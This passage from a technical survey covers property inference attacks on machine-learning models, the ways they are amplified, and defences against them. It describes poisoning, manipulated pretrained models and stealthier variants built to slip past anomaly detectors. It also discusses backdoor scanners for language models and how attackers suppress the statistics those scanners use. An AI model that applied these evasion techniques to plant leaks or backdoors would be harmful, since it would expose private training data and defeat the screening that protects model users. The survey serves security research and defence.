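| Manipulated upstream model | The pretrained model | Parameters; scores work for less rare properties | 10 photographs in 10,000 | None for tests on parameters; 640 for meta-classifiers | Up to 0.9 points less accuracy on the advertised task |
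| Malicious participant | Her own updates | The shared model after every round | 16 photographs in one batch of 32 | None | Very little, because her updates follow the protocol |
| Malicious training code | The code the victim runs | Scores or parameters | For membership, single records | None in principle, if the code stores a count | The code, if anyone reads it |

No published experiment appears to have run all five routes on the same data. The most trustworthy comparisons are within a single study, where only the tampering changes. For example, Tian and colleagues tested normal and manipulated upstream models, and Chase and colleagues ran tests with and without poisoning. Among these studies, only Chaudhari and colleagues directly compare two amplification methods, and both methods poison data.

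Poisoning and the manipulated upstream model can be compared roughly, because both studies tested for properties in about 0.1% of the data. One common scale is the number of training records that someone would have to draw at random to do as well. If she draws n records and says "present" whenever she sees the property, she is never wrong when it is absent. When a share s of the records have the property, she misses it with probability (1 − s)ⁿ. At even odds, an attack with accuracy ω is therefore worth

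n = log(2(1 − ω)) / log(1 − s)

records. With eight poisoned examples, SNAP was at least 95% accurate on groups that made up between 0.05% and 0.2% of the data. That is worth at least 1,150 records for the most common of these shares and 4,600 for the rarest.

Tian and colleagues report AUCs, which first have to be converted into accuracies. Their lowest AUC with ten examples in 10,000 was 0.89, for senior people. If the scores with and without the property follow two bell curves of equal width, this corresponds to an accuracy of about 81% at the best threshold, which is equivalent to about 950 records. Their attack through an online service had an AUC above 0.9 once fifty examples had the property, which is equivalent to at least 200 records.

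On this scale, poisoning works better for an attacker who can only query the model, and it requires far fewer shadow models. But SNAP's rare groups were values in a column of census data, while Tian and colleagues' targets had to be recognised in photographs, which could explain part of the gap. The evidence that both methods extract more than attacks on an ordinary classifier is much stronger, since most of the passive attacks described earlier extracted the equivalent of fewer than twenty records.

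The joint-training results can't be placed on this scale, because the attacker sees a separate update for each batch. Sixteen photographs of a man make up half of one batch, however small their share of the whole dataset. Chen and Pattabiraman's figures can't be placed on it either, because they measure membership inference.

The sources disagree about what a victim would notice. Wen and colleagues assume that their attacker cannot change the model's architecture, because they think changes to code are much more likely to be detected than changes to weights, which people rarely inspect. They also expect developers to find and remove mislabelled records when they curate their data. *Don't Trust the AI Ecosystem* includes a user study in which most participants failed to detect or question a malicious training pipeline, though its findings are preliminary and qualitative. They can both be right,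 because the study concerns what people do in practice and Wen and colleagues consider what a careful person could find. Someone who reads a training script line by line may see that it counts women, but nobody can see this from a list of weights.

Performance is an unreliable warning sign for any of these routes. After fine-tuning, the image model CLIP was 74.8% accurate on ImageNet with Wen and colleagues' tampering and 75.0% without it. Tampering changed their medical model more, but it made the model perform better. Before fine-tuning, the tampered model's loss on medical text was 1.42, compared with 5.01 for the normal model, probably because the attacker had already trained it on similar text. A victim might think they had simply chosen a model well suited to their data.

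### Combining property inference with other attacks

An attacker can also use one attack to help another after training. *Amplifying Machine Learning Attacks Through Strategic Compositions* tested four combinations and excluded attacks on the training process. The figures below are for ResNet18, a small image model, on the image dataset CIFAR10.

Adversarial examples helped with property inference, as described earlier, and also raised the accuracy of membership inference from 66% to 85%. In the other two combinations, property inference was the supporting attack. The attacker used the inferred share to balance the training data for an attribute-inference attack, whose accuracy rose from 50% to 89%. The gain was probably so large because unbalanced data had badly handicapped the original attack, so a better-designed one might gain less.

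Using the inferred share to correct the results of membership inference helped much less, raising accuracy from 63% to 67%. The idea is sound, though. Suppose 90% of the training records belong to women, and an attacker has a list with equal numbers of members and non-members, where half the non-members are women. Even before querying the model, the attacker knows that a woman on the list has a 64% chance of being a member and a man has a 17% chance. The benefit shrinks as the training set becomes more like the rest of the population.

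Duddu and colleagues extend this to attackers with different goals who trade with each other. An attacker looking for an adversarial example may send a model thousands of queries and throw away most of the answers. Another attacker could use those answers to build a shadow model, so the two could share the cost of the queries. Sharing answers could remove one weakness of passive property inference, which revealed much less when the attacker's shadow models were of a different type from the victim's. Duddu and colleagues confirmed five previously unexplored combinations by experiment.

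*Loss Landscape Poisoning* considers the same attack from three positions, with the attacker controlling the training process, supplying data, or taking part in federated learning. In each case, the attacker extracts a secret through ordinary queries. The paper says direct control of training may be unrealistic outside federated learning, so it also tests data poisoning. Nobody seems to have tried the same with a property of a whole dataset.

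### Which method suits which position

Someone who sells data or contributes to a pool is best placed to poison a training set. She can do it with few records, and later she needs only query access to the model. But each campaign affects only the datasets that include her records.

The publisher of a pretrained model can reach everyone who downloads it, including organisations that would never accept outside data. However, she has less control over what happens after the download, because her method has been shown to work only when victims freeze the layers she expects.

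A member of a training consortium receives the parameters in every round, so she doesn't have to wait for a release. If she attacks passively and keeps every copy, she can choose the property after training has finished. An active attack gives her a stronger signal, but she can't wait until then to choose the property. She is well placed to infer a property in a group of a few hospitals, but not in a network of a million phones.

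Malicious training code could in principle outperform all of these methods, because it can record an exact count regardless of what the model learns. But it is the only one whose purpose a reviewer can see by reading it, and it does not work against an organisation that writes its own. Attackers with no role in training can use only passive attacks, which are good enough for common properties of many generative models but seldom for rare properties of classifiers.

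No method is best in every setting because each one depends on a different kind of trust. A company that fine-tunes a downloaded model on its own photographs, with its own scripts, is mainly at risk from the model's publisher. If several hospitals train a model from scratch with code they have checked, the greater risk is an attack by one of the hospitals.

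## Detecting a manipulated pretrained model

Before building on a pretrained model it has downloaded, a company can inspect the model's parameters, run its own training photographs through the frozen layers, and look at the activations. But it doesn't know which property an attacker might want to infer, and it can't test every possible property because a varied set of photographs has far too many. Tian and colleagues considered a company in this position that also knows how their attack works. They proposed two checks, then built a version of the attack that evades both.

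### Counting zeros

The simple attack keeps the secreting activations at zero on photographs without the target property. Few photographs in a typical training set have the property, so these activations are zero on almost every photograph. If ten of a company's 10,000 photographs show the targeted man, 16 of the gender-recognition model's 1,280 activations will be at or near zero on the other 9,990. In the smile-detection and age-prediction models, a whole channel of 196 activations will be at or near zero on nearly every photograph.

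The company looks for this by running a random sample of its photographs through the frozen layers and counting how often each activation is zero. It doesn't have to guess the property, and the check works even if none of its photographs have it.

Zeros alone don't prove tampering. Many image models use ReLU, which often sets ordinary activations to zero too, and a few may be zero for every input. The company therefore needs a clean model of the same design for comparison. Tian and colleagues considered this kind of detection trivial and ran no experiments on it, so its false-alarm rate is unknown. The company could also delete any suspicious activations it finds. This should barely affect its detector because those activations are almost always zero, but nobody seems to have tested it.

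### Looking for unusual photographs

The second check looks for photographs that produce unusual activations. If the model responds strongly to one man, his photographs will be outliers, and someone who looks through the outliers may notice that he keeps appearing. Tian and colleagues tried finding the outliers with k-means, principal component analysis (PCA) and Spectre. All three treat each photograph's activations as a point in a space with one dimension per activation.

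K-means divides the points into clusters. With two clusters, it starts from two centres, assigns each point to the nearer one, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. Ideally, the man's photographs would form their own cluster. But if only ten of the 10,000 photographs show him, k-means may fit the data better by splitting it along a broader difference, such as the angle of the face.

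PCA finds the direction v in which the points vary most. Each photograph's outlier score is

|h · v|

where h is its list of activations after subtracting the average. *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018) proposed a check of this kind for finding poisoned training examples. It works when the averages of the clean and poisoned groups are far apart compared with the variation within each group.

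PCA can miss the man if something else varies more than the model's response to him. Suppose the model has only two activations. The first depends on lighting and has a standard deviation of 10. The second has a standard deviation of 1 but averages 6 points higher on the man's photographs, which are 100 of the 5,000. The variance is 100 in the first direction and about 1.7 in the second, so PCA scores the photographs by their lighting.

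Spectre corrects for this. Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *SPECTRE*, designed it to find poisoned training examples in four steps.

1. Keep only the k directions in which the points vary most. Estimating how thousands of activations vary together would take far more examples than most datasets have.
2. Estimate the mean and covariance of the clean examples, using a method that limits the influence of a small unusual group.
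3. Rescale the points so that the clean examples vary equally in every direction, which statisticians call whitening.
4. Give each example an outlier score and flag the highest.

In the example with two activations, whitening reduces the variance due to lighting from 100 to 1 and leaves the variance in the second direction at about 1.7, which is now the larger of the two. The man's photographs are about six standard deviations from the rest. The second step matters because an ordinary covariance estimate would include his photographs. Whitening with that estimate would make the variance exactly 1 in both directions, so neither would stand out.

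The score in the fourth step is

τ = h̃ᵀQh̃ / Tr(Q), where Q = exp( α(Σ̃ − I) / (‖Σ̃‖ − 1) )

Here h̃ is the example's whitened list of activations, Σ̃ is the covariance of all the whitened examples, ‖Σ̃‖ is the largest variance in any direction, I is the identity matrix and Tr(Q) is the sum of Q's diagonal entries. The constant α sets how much more weight directions with extra variance get in the score. If α is 0, all directions count equally, and if α is very large, only the direction with the most variance counts. Hayase and colleagues set α to 4 because each extreme failed against some attacks.

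In one test, an attacker added 250 pictures with one altered pixel and a false label to a class of 5,000 clean ones, so that the trained model would misclassify any picture with that pixel. After each method removed the pictures it flagged and the model was retrained, the attack still worked on 88% of test pictures with PCA, 90% with k-means and 0.1% with Spectre. With 500 altered pictures, PCA also worked, reducing the attack's success rate to 0.4%, but k-means left it at 82%.

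Tian and colleagues ran the three methods on the victims' photographs, using activations from the manipulated upstream models. Each method flagged 1.5 times as many photographs as had the property. Against the simple attack, Spectre found about 80% of the photographs with the property in most gender-recognition and smile-detection settings, and about 60% in age prediction. At a rate of 80%, if ten photographs show the man, the company would check fifteen flagged photographs and find him in eight.

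A real company would find this harder because it wouldn't know how many photographs to flag. If it flagged 150, the man would appear in at most ten of them. Tian and colleagues assumed that the defender could roughly estimate the number, and they did not test whether people can spot what the flagged photographs have in common. Spotting the shared feature should be easy when it is one man's face but harder when it is a broad group such as senior people. Clean models also produce outliers, and those may share a feature by chance. Unlike counting zeros, this check works only if some photographs in the company's data have the property.

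### A version that blends in

In the stealthier attack, the secreting activations are nonzero for every example, so a defender can't find them by counting zeros. They are still stronger for examples with the property, but by a smaller margin than before. The attacker also trains the model so that the activations have similar overall statistics with and without the property, and she picks the secreting activations at random instead of using a whole channel.

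The three anomaly detectors mostly failed against this version. They found fewer than 10% of the examples with the property in every setting except smile detection with 100 or 150 such examples among 5,000, where they found fewer than 20%. If they found 20% of 100 such examples, a company that flagged 150 photographs would find 20 with the property, compared with three if it chose the same number at random. A company that already suspected the right property might notice the excess.

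These rates are low partly because Tian and colleagues adjusted the strength of the attack until the same three detectors no longer caught it. A detector that the attacker didn't know about might do better.

Stealth also makes the attack less sensitive. The table compares AUCs for training sets of 10,000.

| Task | Property | Normal model | Simple attack, 100 examples | Stealthier attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
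| Gender recognition | A particular person | Below 0.6 | 1.0 | Above 0.95 with at least 50 examples |
| Smile detection | Senior people | Below 0.6 | 1.0 | Above 0.78 with over 100 examples |
| Age prediction | Asian people | Below 0.77 | 1.0 | Above 0.9 with over 100 examples |

For gender recognition, the simple attack's variance test exceeded 0.95 with only twenty examples. The loss was largest for smile detection. If the scores follow two bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.78 means that the attacker is right about 71% of the time when both answers are equally likely. With 100 senior people among 10,000 photographs, someone who drew about 54 at random would be right as often.

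The attacker can also no longer use the parameter difference and variance tests, which take the least computation, because every photograph now changes the secreting parameters. She has to use the confidence score test or train shadow models for a meta-classifier. The upstream models lost at most 0.7 percentage points of accuracy, so their performance would not reveal the attack.

### Searching for the altered activations

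If the company could work out which activations the attacker had altered, it could examine only those, where the difference between people with and without the property is greatest. It cannot feasibly find them by trying every combination, because there are more than 2 × 10³⁶ ways to choose 16 activations out of 1,280, and checking a billion a second would take about 7 × 10¹⁹ years.

The company could instead look for individual activations that behave oddly, without having to find all sixteen at once. Tian and colleagues tried two such searches under conditions that favoured the defender. They told it how many activations the attacker had altered, and used only inputs without the property.

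The first search averaged each activation over many inputs and flagged those with the smallest averages. It flagged 1.5 times as many activations as the attacker had altered. For gender recognition, it flagged 24 activations and found at most 11.3% of the 16 altered ones, or fewer than two. Random guessing would find 1.9%. For smile detection and age prediction, it found less than 1.5% of the 196 altered activations, or fewer than three.

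The second search listed the smallest activations for each input, five times as many as the attacker had altered, and kept only those that appeared on every list. In most settings, none did. The F1 score stayed below 0.009 in tests with between 100 and 10,000 inputs. The rule is very strict because it discards an altered activation that is missing from even one list.

The reasoning behind both searches also has a gap. The secreting activations are smaller for people without the property than for people with it, but not necessarily smaller than the model's other activations. The stealthier training penalises them on people without the property only when their combined size exceeds that of all the other activations. If 16 activations had the same combined size as the other 1,264, each would be about nine times as large as a typical one. Searching for activations that are unusually large, or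 occasionally much larger than usual, might therefore work better. Tian and colleagues did not report trying either search, and they left open whether the attack could be detected from the overall distribution of activations.

A company could also group its photographs by person and check whether the model responds unusually to anyone. This is more feasible than checking every possible property, because a dataset contains a limited number of people but may have countless properties. The check would help only against attacks on named individuals, and it would need a clean model for comparison, since an ordinary face-recognition model may also respond strongly to particular faces.

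### Scanners for other kinds of tampering

Most research on screening pretrained models looks for backdoors, which make a model misbehave when its input contains a trigger, such as a small pattern in a picture or a phrase in a prompt. TrojAI, a research programme run by a US intelligence agency, worked on this problem from 2019. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes two main approaches. Weight analysis looks for statistical anomalies in the parameters without running the model. It is fast and works best on small models when the defender has other models for reference, but it works much less well on large ones. Trigger inversion works backwards to find an input that activates the backdoor. It takes more computation but was arguably more successful in the programme's competitions.

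Neither approach transfers easily to property inference. Trigger inversion works back from a wrong output, but a model that amplifies a property doesn't need to produce one. It can classify the man's photographs correctly, and the leak appears only after the victim has trained on them. Weight analysis looks more promising because it doesn't depend on a trigger and the models in these experiments were small. A defender could train a detector on the weights of many normal and manipulated upstream models. But Reese and colleagues report that methods developed for one type of AI often fail on another, so a detector trained on backdoors might not recognise this kind of tampering.

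They also found that ordinary models can develop "natural" trojans by learning misleading shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass. This makes it harder to tell a flawed model from a sabotaged one, and a search for secreting activations could have the same problem.

More recent scanners also look for triggers. *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (2026) introduces DFBScanner, which examines a model's final-layer parameters for signs that a backdoor favours one label. Its benchmark has more than 5,000 backdoored models, covering 12 types of network and 20 types of attack. A property inference attacker doesn't need the model to favour any label, and the victim usually replaces the final layer.

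Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that gets a language model to repeat text it has memorised, then searches that text for likely triggers. Microsoft tested it on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters and reports few false positives. It works best when the trigger always produces the same response, and Microsoft has not tried it on models that handle images.

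Broader triggers are harder to find this way. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested a similar sampling step on a model whose trigger was an obsessive interest in Harry Potter. Only one of 512 samples was related to the backdoor. A target property is more like this trigger than like a fixed phrase, because the same man can appear in many different photographs.

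Attackers can adapt to these scanners too. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a method that can often identify part of a trigger phrase from the weights alone, out of a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens. It also shows that an attacker who knows which statistic the method uses can suppress that statistic during training without weakening the backdoor. In the experiments of Tian and colleagues, by contrast, the attacker had to accept a weaker attack for stealth.

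None of these scanners appears to have been tested on a model built to amplify property leakage. The closest test is in *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs*, where the tampered model leaks individual fine-tuning queries rather than a property of the dataset. Simple detection did not fully solve the problem there.

### Retraining more layers

A company that can't tell whether a model is safe could retrain more of its layers. This might disrupt the simple attack, which relies on those layers staying frozen. Retraining might also weaken the stealthier attack, which doesn't need zeros but needs the activations to keep responding more strongly to the property. Neither effect appears to have been measured.

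Retraining also has a cost, because training many layers on a small dataset can make the detector less accurate.

It is also not a reliable safeguard against privacy attacks in general, since Feng and Tramèr's attack survived it. Compressing the model may not help either. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* reports that Wen and colleagues' attack on individual records remains effective after quantisation.

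### Models with a verified origin

Tian and colleagues conclude that people should use pretrained models only from providers they trust. Users still need to check that the file they download is the one the provider released. Wen and colleagues recommend that developers publish checksums, short codes calculated from a file that change if anyone alters the file. Users could then detect a modified copy of a well-known model uploaded by an attacker.

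A digital signature also shows who released the file. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, has published a standard for signing models, and NVIDIA uses it for the models in its public catalogue. But *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) reports that checking signatures on download is still a manual step. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) adds that people often run a quantised version of a model, which is no longer the file that the developer signed.

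Signatures don't help if the provider is the attacker, because the manipulated model would carry a valid signature. The company would need to know how the provider trained the model. *Atlas* (2025) proposes a system for recording each stage of a model's development so that an outside verifier can check for tampering. Such a record could expose the attack, because the attacker has to add unusual data to the upstream training set. For example, 342 photographs of one man would be suspicious in a dataset made up mostly of objects and animals.

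But the record would have to be complete. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) points out that there is no efficient way to prove cryptographically which data produced a given model, so a dishonest provider could publish a signed model with a record that leaves out the 342 photographs.

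## Hiding dataset properties and proving them

Screening cannot guarantee that a pretrained model is clean, so a company may try instead to limit what its finished detector can reveal. The usual tool for protecting training data is differential privacy. A training procedure M is ε-differentially private if, for any two training sets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set T of possible models,

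Pr(M(D) in T) ≤ e^ε · Pr(M(D′) in T)

When ε is 1, replacing one record with another can make any outcome at most 2.7 times as likely. The usual way to train a differentially private model is to cap each record's influence on every training step and add random noise.

### Why differential privacy does not hide a share

If two training sets differ in k records, the bound applies once for each replaced record, so the factor grows to e^(kε). This result is called group privacy. An attacker who starts with even odds can then be right with a probability of at most

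e^(kε) / (1 + e^(kε))

| Records that differ | Highest possible accuracy, ε = 1 | Highest possible accuracy, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 52.5% |
| 10 | 99.995% | 73% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 99.995% |
| 3,000 | almost 100% | almost 100% |

If women make up 50% of the faces in one set of 10,000 photographs and 20% in another, the sets differ in at least 3,000 records. Differential privacy therefore places no useful limit on how well an attacker can tell them apart.

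A simple example shows that a differentially private output can leak the share, which a loose limit alone doesn't prove. Suppose the company publishes the number of women after adding noise from a Laplace distribution with scale 1/ε. This satisfies differential privacy because replacing one record changes the count by at most one. At an ε of 1, the noise has a standard deviation of about 1.4 women, so anyone can tell 5,000 women from 2,000. Trained models can leak in the same way, and differential privacy did little to stop the poisoning attack SNAP.

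The bound can help when very few records have the property. Zhang, Ohrimenko and Cummings (2020), in *Attribute Privacy*, note that group guarantees are meaningful only for groups that are small relative to the dataset. If ten photographs show one man, and he is equally likely to be in the dataset or not, an ε of 0.1 limits an existence test to 73% accuracy. The company could get the same limit with an ε of 1 by treating all his photographs as one record, but it would have to know which photographs show the same person.

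This limit holds even if the upstream model is manipulated, because the definition covers every starting point that doesn't depend on the private photographs. But noise strong enough to hide ten photographs also hides most of what the model could learn from them. Common training methods also allow the limit to fail with a small probability δ, which grows with the size of the group.

### Deleting the sensitive column

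An owner could delete the column that records the property, but other columns often reveal it. For example, a census record that lists someone as a wife also reveals her sex. In *Lessons Learned*, Stock and colleagues deleted the target column from census data and reduced an attack's accuracy from 91.5% to 63.5%. Replacing the records with artificial ones reduced it to 61.5%, and k-anonymisation, which makes records less distinctive by grouping similar ones, reduced it to 63%. These three changes lowered the model's own accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

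The remaining leak could be larger than these figures suggest, because the attacker trained her shadow models on unprocessed data and could retrain them with the same column deleted. Deleting the column can even create a leak. Hartmann and colleagues showed that a model trained without each person's sex may have to learn an average that depends on the share of women.

Stock and colleagues also added noise to training photographs of faces to hide the dataset's racial make-up. Random grey-level noise reduced the attack's accuracy from 86.5% to 52%, but lowered the model's accuracy on its task by 13 points. Scattered black and white pixels reduced the attack's accuracy to 53% and lowered the model's by 4.4 points. The attacker again did not adapt to the defence.

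### Declaring a property secret

A more principled approach is to define privacy in terms of the property itself. Kifer and Machanavajjhala proposed a framework for this in 2014, called Pufferfish privacy. The owner specifies a list of possible secrets, which pairs of secrets an attacker must not be able to tell apart, and a set of distributions that could plausibly have produced the data. One pair might be "half the customers are women" and "a fifth of the customers are women". For every such pair sᵢ and sⱼ, and every plausible distribution θ, the output of M must satisfy

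Pr(M(X) in T, given sᵢ and θ) ≤ e^ε · Pr(M(X) in T, given sⱼ and θ)

where X is the dataset. *Privacy Preserving Reinforcement Learning for Population Processes* (2024) interprets this as a limit on belief: seeing the output can raise the odds of one secret over the other by a factor of at most e^ε. At an ε of 0.5, an attacker who starts with even odds can become at most 62% certain.

Zhang and colleagues applied the framework to properties of whole datasets and defined two versions of what they called attribute privacy. Dataset attribute privacy hides a fact about the records the owner holds, such as the share of a hospital's patients who have a disease, even if the rate in the general population is public. Distributional attribute privacy hides a fact about the population the records came from, which might be the customers a company targets. *Making Sense of Private Advertising* (2025)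 uses attribute privacy to protect the share of an advertising audience that has a sensitive attribute.

To hide a dataset property, Zhang and colleagues add Gaussian noise to the number the owner wants to publish. They first compute Δ, the largest difference that the secret can make to the expected value of that number. The noise then has variance

σ² = (cΔ/ε)² − V, where c = √(2 · ln(1.25/δ))

Here V is how much the published number varies, before any noise is added, when the secret is fixed. If the formula gives a negative number, the owner adds no noise.

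In their example, a school wants to publish its students' average weight without revealing their average family income. Suppose it has 1,000 students, weights have a standard deviation of 15 kg, and incomes have a standard deviation of $40,000. An outsider knows only that the average income is between $50,000 and $90,000. Let ε be 1 and δ be 0.00001, which makes c about 4.8. The amount of noise then depends on the absolute value of the correlation between weight and income.

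| Correlation | Δ | Standard deviation of the noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.5 kg | 7.3 kg |
| 0.01 | 0.15 kg | 0.55 kg |
| 0.005 | 0.075 kg | none |

A correlation of 0.1 makes the published average almost useless, while a correlation of 0.005 doesn't reduce its usefulness. The guarantee also depends on the assumed distributions. This version requires the published number to follow a bell curve once the secret is fixed, but Zhang and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee for data that only approximately fit this assumption.

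Their method for distributional secrets uses a map of which attributes influence one another. If the school publishes how many students are taller than 5 feet 6 inches, it may not need to add noise, because their map connects height to family income only through gender. If it publishes how many students are tall and have high SAT scores, it has to add noise, because SAT scores depend more directly on income. The noise scales with how much the count could change if every SAT score changed. That could be as much as the total number of students, so the noise would make the published count useless.

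No one appears to have applied these methods to a full neural network. The owner would need to know how the expected value of every parameter depends on the secret, and no formula gives this for a large network. *Pufferfish Privacy* (2022) says that the general framework is hard to work with and derive mechanisms for because it is so flexible.

### Resampling to a fixed share

A simpler option is to always train on the same share of a group, whatever its true share is. Suppose a company always trains on 2,000 photographs of women and 2,000 of men, chosen at random from its customers. If the possible customer bases differ only in their share of women, the training set has the same distribution for all of them. No attack on the model can then infer that share better than chance, even with full access to the parameters and full knowledge of the defence.

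To balance its data, a company with photographs of 8,000 women and 2,000 men would have to discard 6,000 photographs of women. It also has to fix the size of the training set as well as the share of women, since the size could otherwise reveal how many photographs it removed. Every record needs a correct label for the property, and the guarantee fails if the women in one possible population differ from those in the other in other ways, such as age. Balancing the data was the only defence that worked against both attacks in Huang and colleagues' tests on language models.

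Resampling doesn't stop data poisoning. In the spam example, the attacker supplied 100 negative emails, which made up 27% of all negative emails if the true share was low and 14% if it was high. Removing negative emails at random leaves these percentages about the same, so the filter's predictions for negative emails still depend on the true share. The owner would have to remove the attacker's emails before resampling.

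Removing a fixed percentage of the records with a property is weaker than resampling to a fixed share, because an attacker who knows the percentage can work out the original share from the new one. In *Secure Confidential Business Information When Sharing Machine Learning Models*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested this method on a bank's data by removing 20% to 80% of the customers who had defaulted on a loan. Removing 80% of them lowers a default rate of 10% to 2.2%. They report that methods of this kind often reduced the model's accuracy considerably. This is surprising for resampling, because at a default rate of 5%, removing 80% of the defaulters removes only 4% of the records.

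### Property unlearning

Stock and colleagues proposed property unlearning, which an owner can use to remove the property from a model after training. The owner builds a meta-classifier, as an attacker would, and applies it to the trained model. If the meta-classifier is 92% confident that the training data were balanced, for instance, the owner adjusts the model's parameters in small steps until that confidence falls to 50%.

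This worked against the meta-classifier that guided the changes. Before unlearning, the attacks were at least 99.3% accurate on handwritten digits, census records and faces. Afterwards, the meta-classifiers could no longer infer the property, and the models had lost an average of 0.2 to 0.8 percentage points of accuracy. Unlearning took at most half a minute per model on average, but the owner first has to train the shadow models. Training 2,000 of them at five minutes each, the time needed for a face model, would take about a week on the researchers' processor.

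Other meta-classifiers could still detect the property. Stock and colleagues adjusted 200 digit models against 15 meta-classifiers in turn, then tested them with five new ones built the same way. Although the new ones' outputs averaged about 50%, some were still confidently right about most or all of the models, while others were confidently wrong. An attacker could find out which kind she had by running the same defence on her own models.

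Two further experiments suggest why unlearning did not generalise. Two meta-classifiers trained on the same shadow models relied on largely different weights in the target, so when the property was hidden from one, the other could still detect it. Stock and colleagues also mapped the models' parameters in two dimensions, without using labels for which models had the property. A simple rule based on distance from the map's centre identified the property with 86.7% accuracy for the digit models and 72% for the face models, but the map showed no such pattern for the census models. The researchers suspect that no adjustment after training can completely remove a property without seriously damaging the model.

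### Defending against an attacker who adapts

Yang and colleagues tried to solve this problem by letting the simulated attacker respond to each change in the model. Their method, D-S²HARE, is for companies that sell access to a trained model but want to keep facts about their business secret.

The simulated attacker has N shadow models. She compares each one's parameters or outputs, Fᵢ, with those of the victim's model, F, and gives the closest ones more weight when she trains her meta-classifier. The weight is

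rᵢ = N · K(Fᵢ, F) / [K(F₁, F) + … + K(F_N, F)], where K(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖² / 2σ²)

With the value of σ² in the main experiments, 0.75, a shadow model at distance 1 from the victim's counts about half as much as an identical one, and a shadow model at distance 3 counts 0.2% as much. The owner then changes the victim's model to increase the attacker's error while keeping it accurate on its task, by maximising

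(attacker's error) − λ · (error on the model's task)

The attacker recalculates her weights and retrains, and the two sides alternate until the model stops changing. The repetition matters because increasing the attacker's error only once could make her reliably wrong, which would also reveal the answer.

Training shadow models takes most of the time, so the owner trains only 100 of them. To get another 400, the owner changes up to 1,000 values in the training data and uses the gradients of the altered records to estimate how the parameters would have changed.

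Yang and colleagues tested the method on 45,211 telemarketing records from a Portuguese bank. The model predicts whether a customer will open a long-term deposit, and the secret is whether the share of customers in default is above or below 5%. They repeated the experiment with 100 random splits of the records between the bank and the attacker. The table compares the full method with two reduced versions. In cells with two figures, the first is for an attacker who sees the model's parameters and the second is for one who sees only its outputs.

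| Version | Attack success | Accuracy on the bank's task | Time to build the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 55% / 52% | 89.7% / 89.6% | 142 s / 259 s |
| Simulated attacker does not adapt | 60% / 61% | 90.0% / 89.0% | 136 s / 232 s |
| All shadow models trained in full | 50% / 50% | 89.0% / 89.3% | 544 s / 650 s |

Guessing would succeed 50% of the time. Yang and colleagues also compared their method with label noise, differential privacy, resampling, property unlearning and a later defence that trains against a fixed attacker. They report that their method had the best combination of secrecy and accuracy. It also did best when they changed the secret to the share of customers with housing loans, used a simpler model, or ran two older attacks that it had not trained against.

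These results are promising, but there are reasons for caution. With 100 cases, each success rate has a standard error of about five percentage points, so the benefit of simulating an adaptive attacker is uncertain. Accuracy is also a poor measure of usefulness here. About 88% of the customers in this dataset did not open a deposit, so a model that always predicted "no" would score almost as well. Yang and colleagues also do not explain how they obtained training sets on both sides of the 5% threshold. Random samples of this size from one bank would all have nearly the same default rate.

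The defence is also sensitive to its settings. When Yang and colleagues allowed only 100 changed values per dataset instead of 1,000, the attack with access to parameters succeeded 67% of the time. The attack succeeded 66% of the time with 1,500 changed values and did no better than chance with 500.

D-S²HARE's designers tested it against an adaptive attacker, but they built this attacker themselves and trained the defence against it. The attacker reweights undefended shadow models. A stronger attacker would run D-S²HARE on her own shadow models, whose default rates she knows, and learn what defended models look like. The designers also didn't test poisoned data or a manipulated upstream model.

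### Rewriting text before publishing it

An organisation that publishes text can't use a model to hide the share of texts with a given property, because anyone can label the texts and count. *QuanText*, by Wang and colleagues, changes the texts instead. The owner lists the attributes that readers care about, such as the topic, stance and sentiment of tweets, and then does the following:

1. Use a similar public dataset to find which attributes depend on which, simplified so that each depends directly on at most one other.
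2. Generate γ possible distributions for each part of this structure, chosen to be far apart.
3. For each part, find the k possibilities closest to the private data and pick one of them at random.
4. Draw a new combination of attributes for each text and match texts to combinations so that as few attributes as possible change.
5. Have a language model rewrite each text to fit its new attributes, reusing relevant phrases from the original.

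The random choice hides the true share, and changing several attributes together stops an attacker from inferring that share from related attributes. For example, if an owner just removed the records of all patients with diabetes, the ages of the remaining patients might still suggest how common the disease was.

Wang and colleagues prove a limit on how often any attacker can guess the exact share. If she would be right with probability α before seeing the texts, then afterwards she is right with a probability of at most

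α · l · (γ/k)^m

where m is the number of distributions the owner has to choose. The factor l measures how much a text's style, such as its length or choice of words, depends on its content, and it is 1 if they are unrelated. The proof also assumes that the language model always follows its instructions.

In practice, the limit can be very weak. For the tweets, m is 11, because there is one distribution for the five topics, one for stance within each topic and one for sentiment within each topic. With the strongest setting in the experiments, a γ/k of 2, the chance of a correct guess can rise by a factor of 2¹¹, or 2,048. If the share could be any of 10,001 values in steps of 0.01%, all equally likely, the limit on that chance is about 20%. If the attacker already knows that the share is a whole percentage, the limit exceeds 100% and is therefore meaningless. The limit is much tighter when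 the owner protects a single attribute, because m is then 1 and the factor is 2.

The private data in the experiments were 3,000 political tweets and sets of 600 conversations from ChatDoctor. The attacker used a language model to label each published text, then counted the labels. As Wang and colleagues lowered γ/k from 12 to 2, the attacker's average error rose from about 1 to about 10 percentage points. Usefulness fell from 0.85 to 0.77 on a score that combines how closely the new texts resemble the originals and how well their attributes match.

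They also tested two ways of generating differentially private text, with ε between 1 and 4. The attacker's error stayed low at every setting, because noise added to individual records largely cancels out in a total. *QuanText* gave a larger attacker error and a higher usefulness score whenever γ/k was 8 or less.

The experiments did not test an adaptive attacker. Wang and colleagues repeated the counting attack with three language models, and the defences ranked similarly with each, but none of these attacks used knowledge of how *QuanText* works. An attacker with that knowledge could list the possible distributions, identify the published one, and work out which true shares would have made it a likely choice. In theory the proven limit applies to this attacker too, but for the tweets it is too loose to be reassuring.

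### When the trainer is the untrusted party

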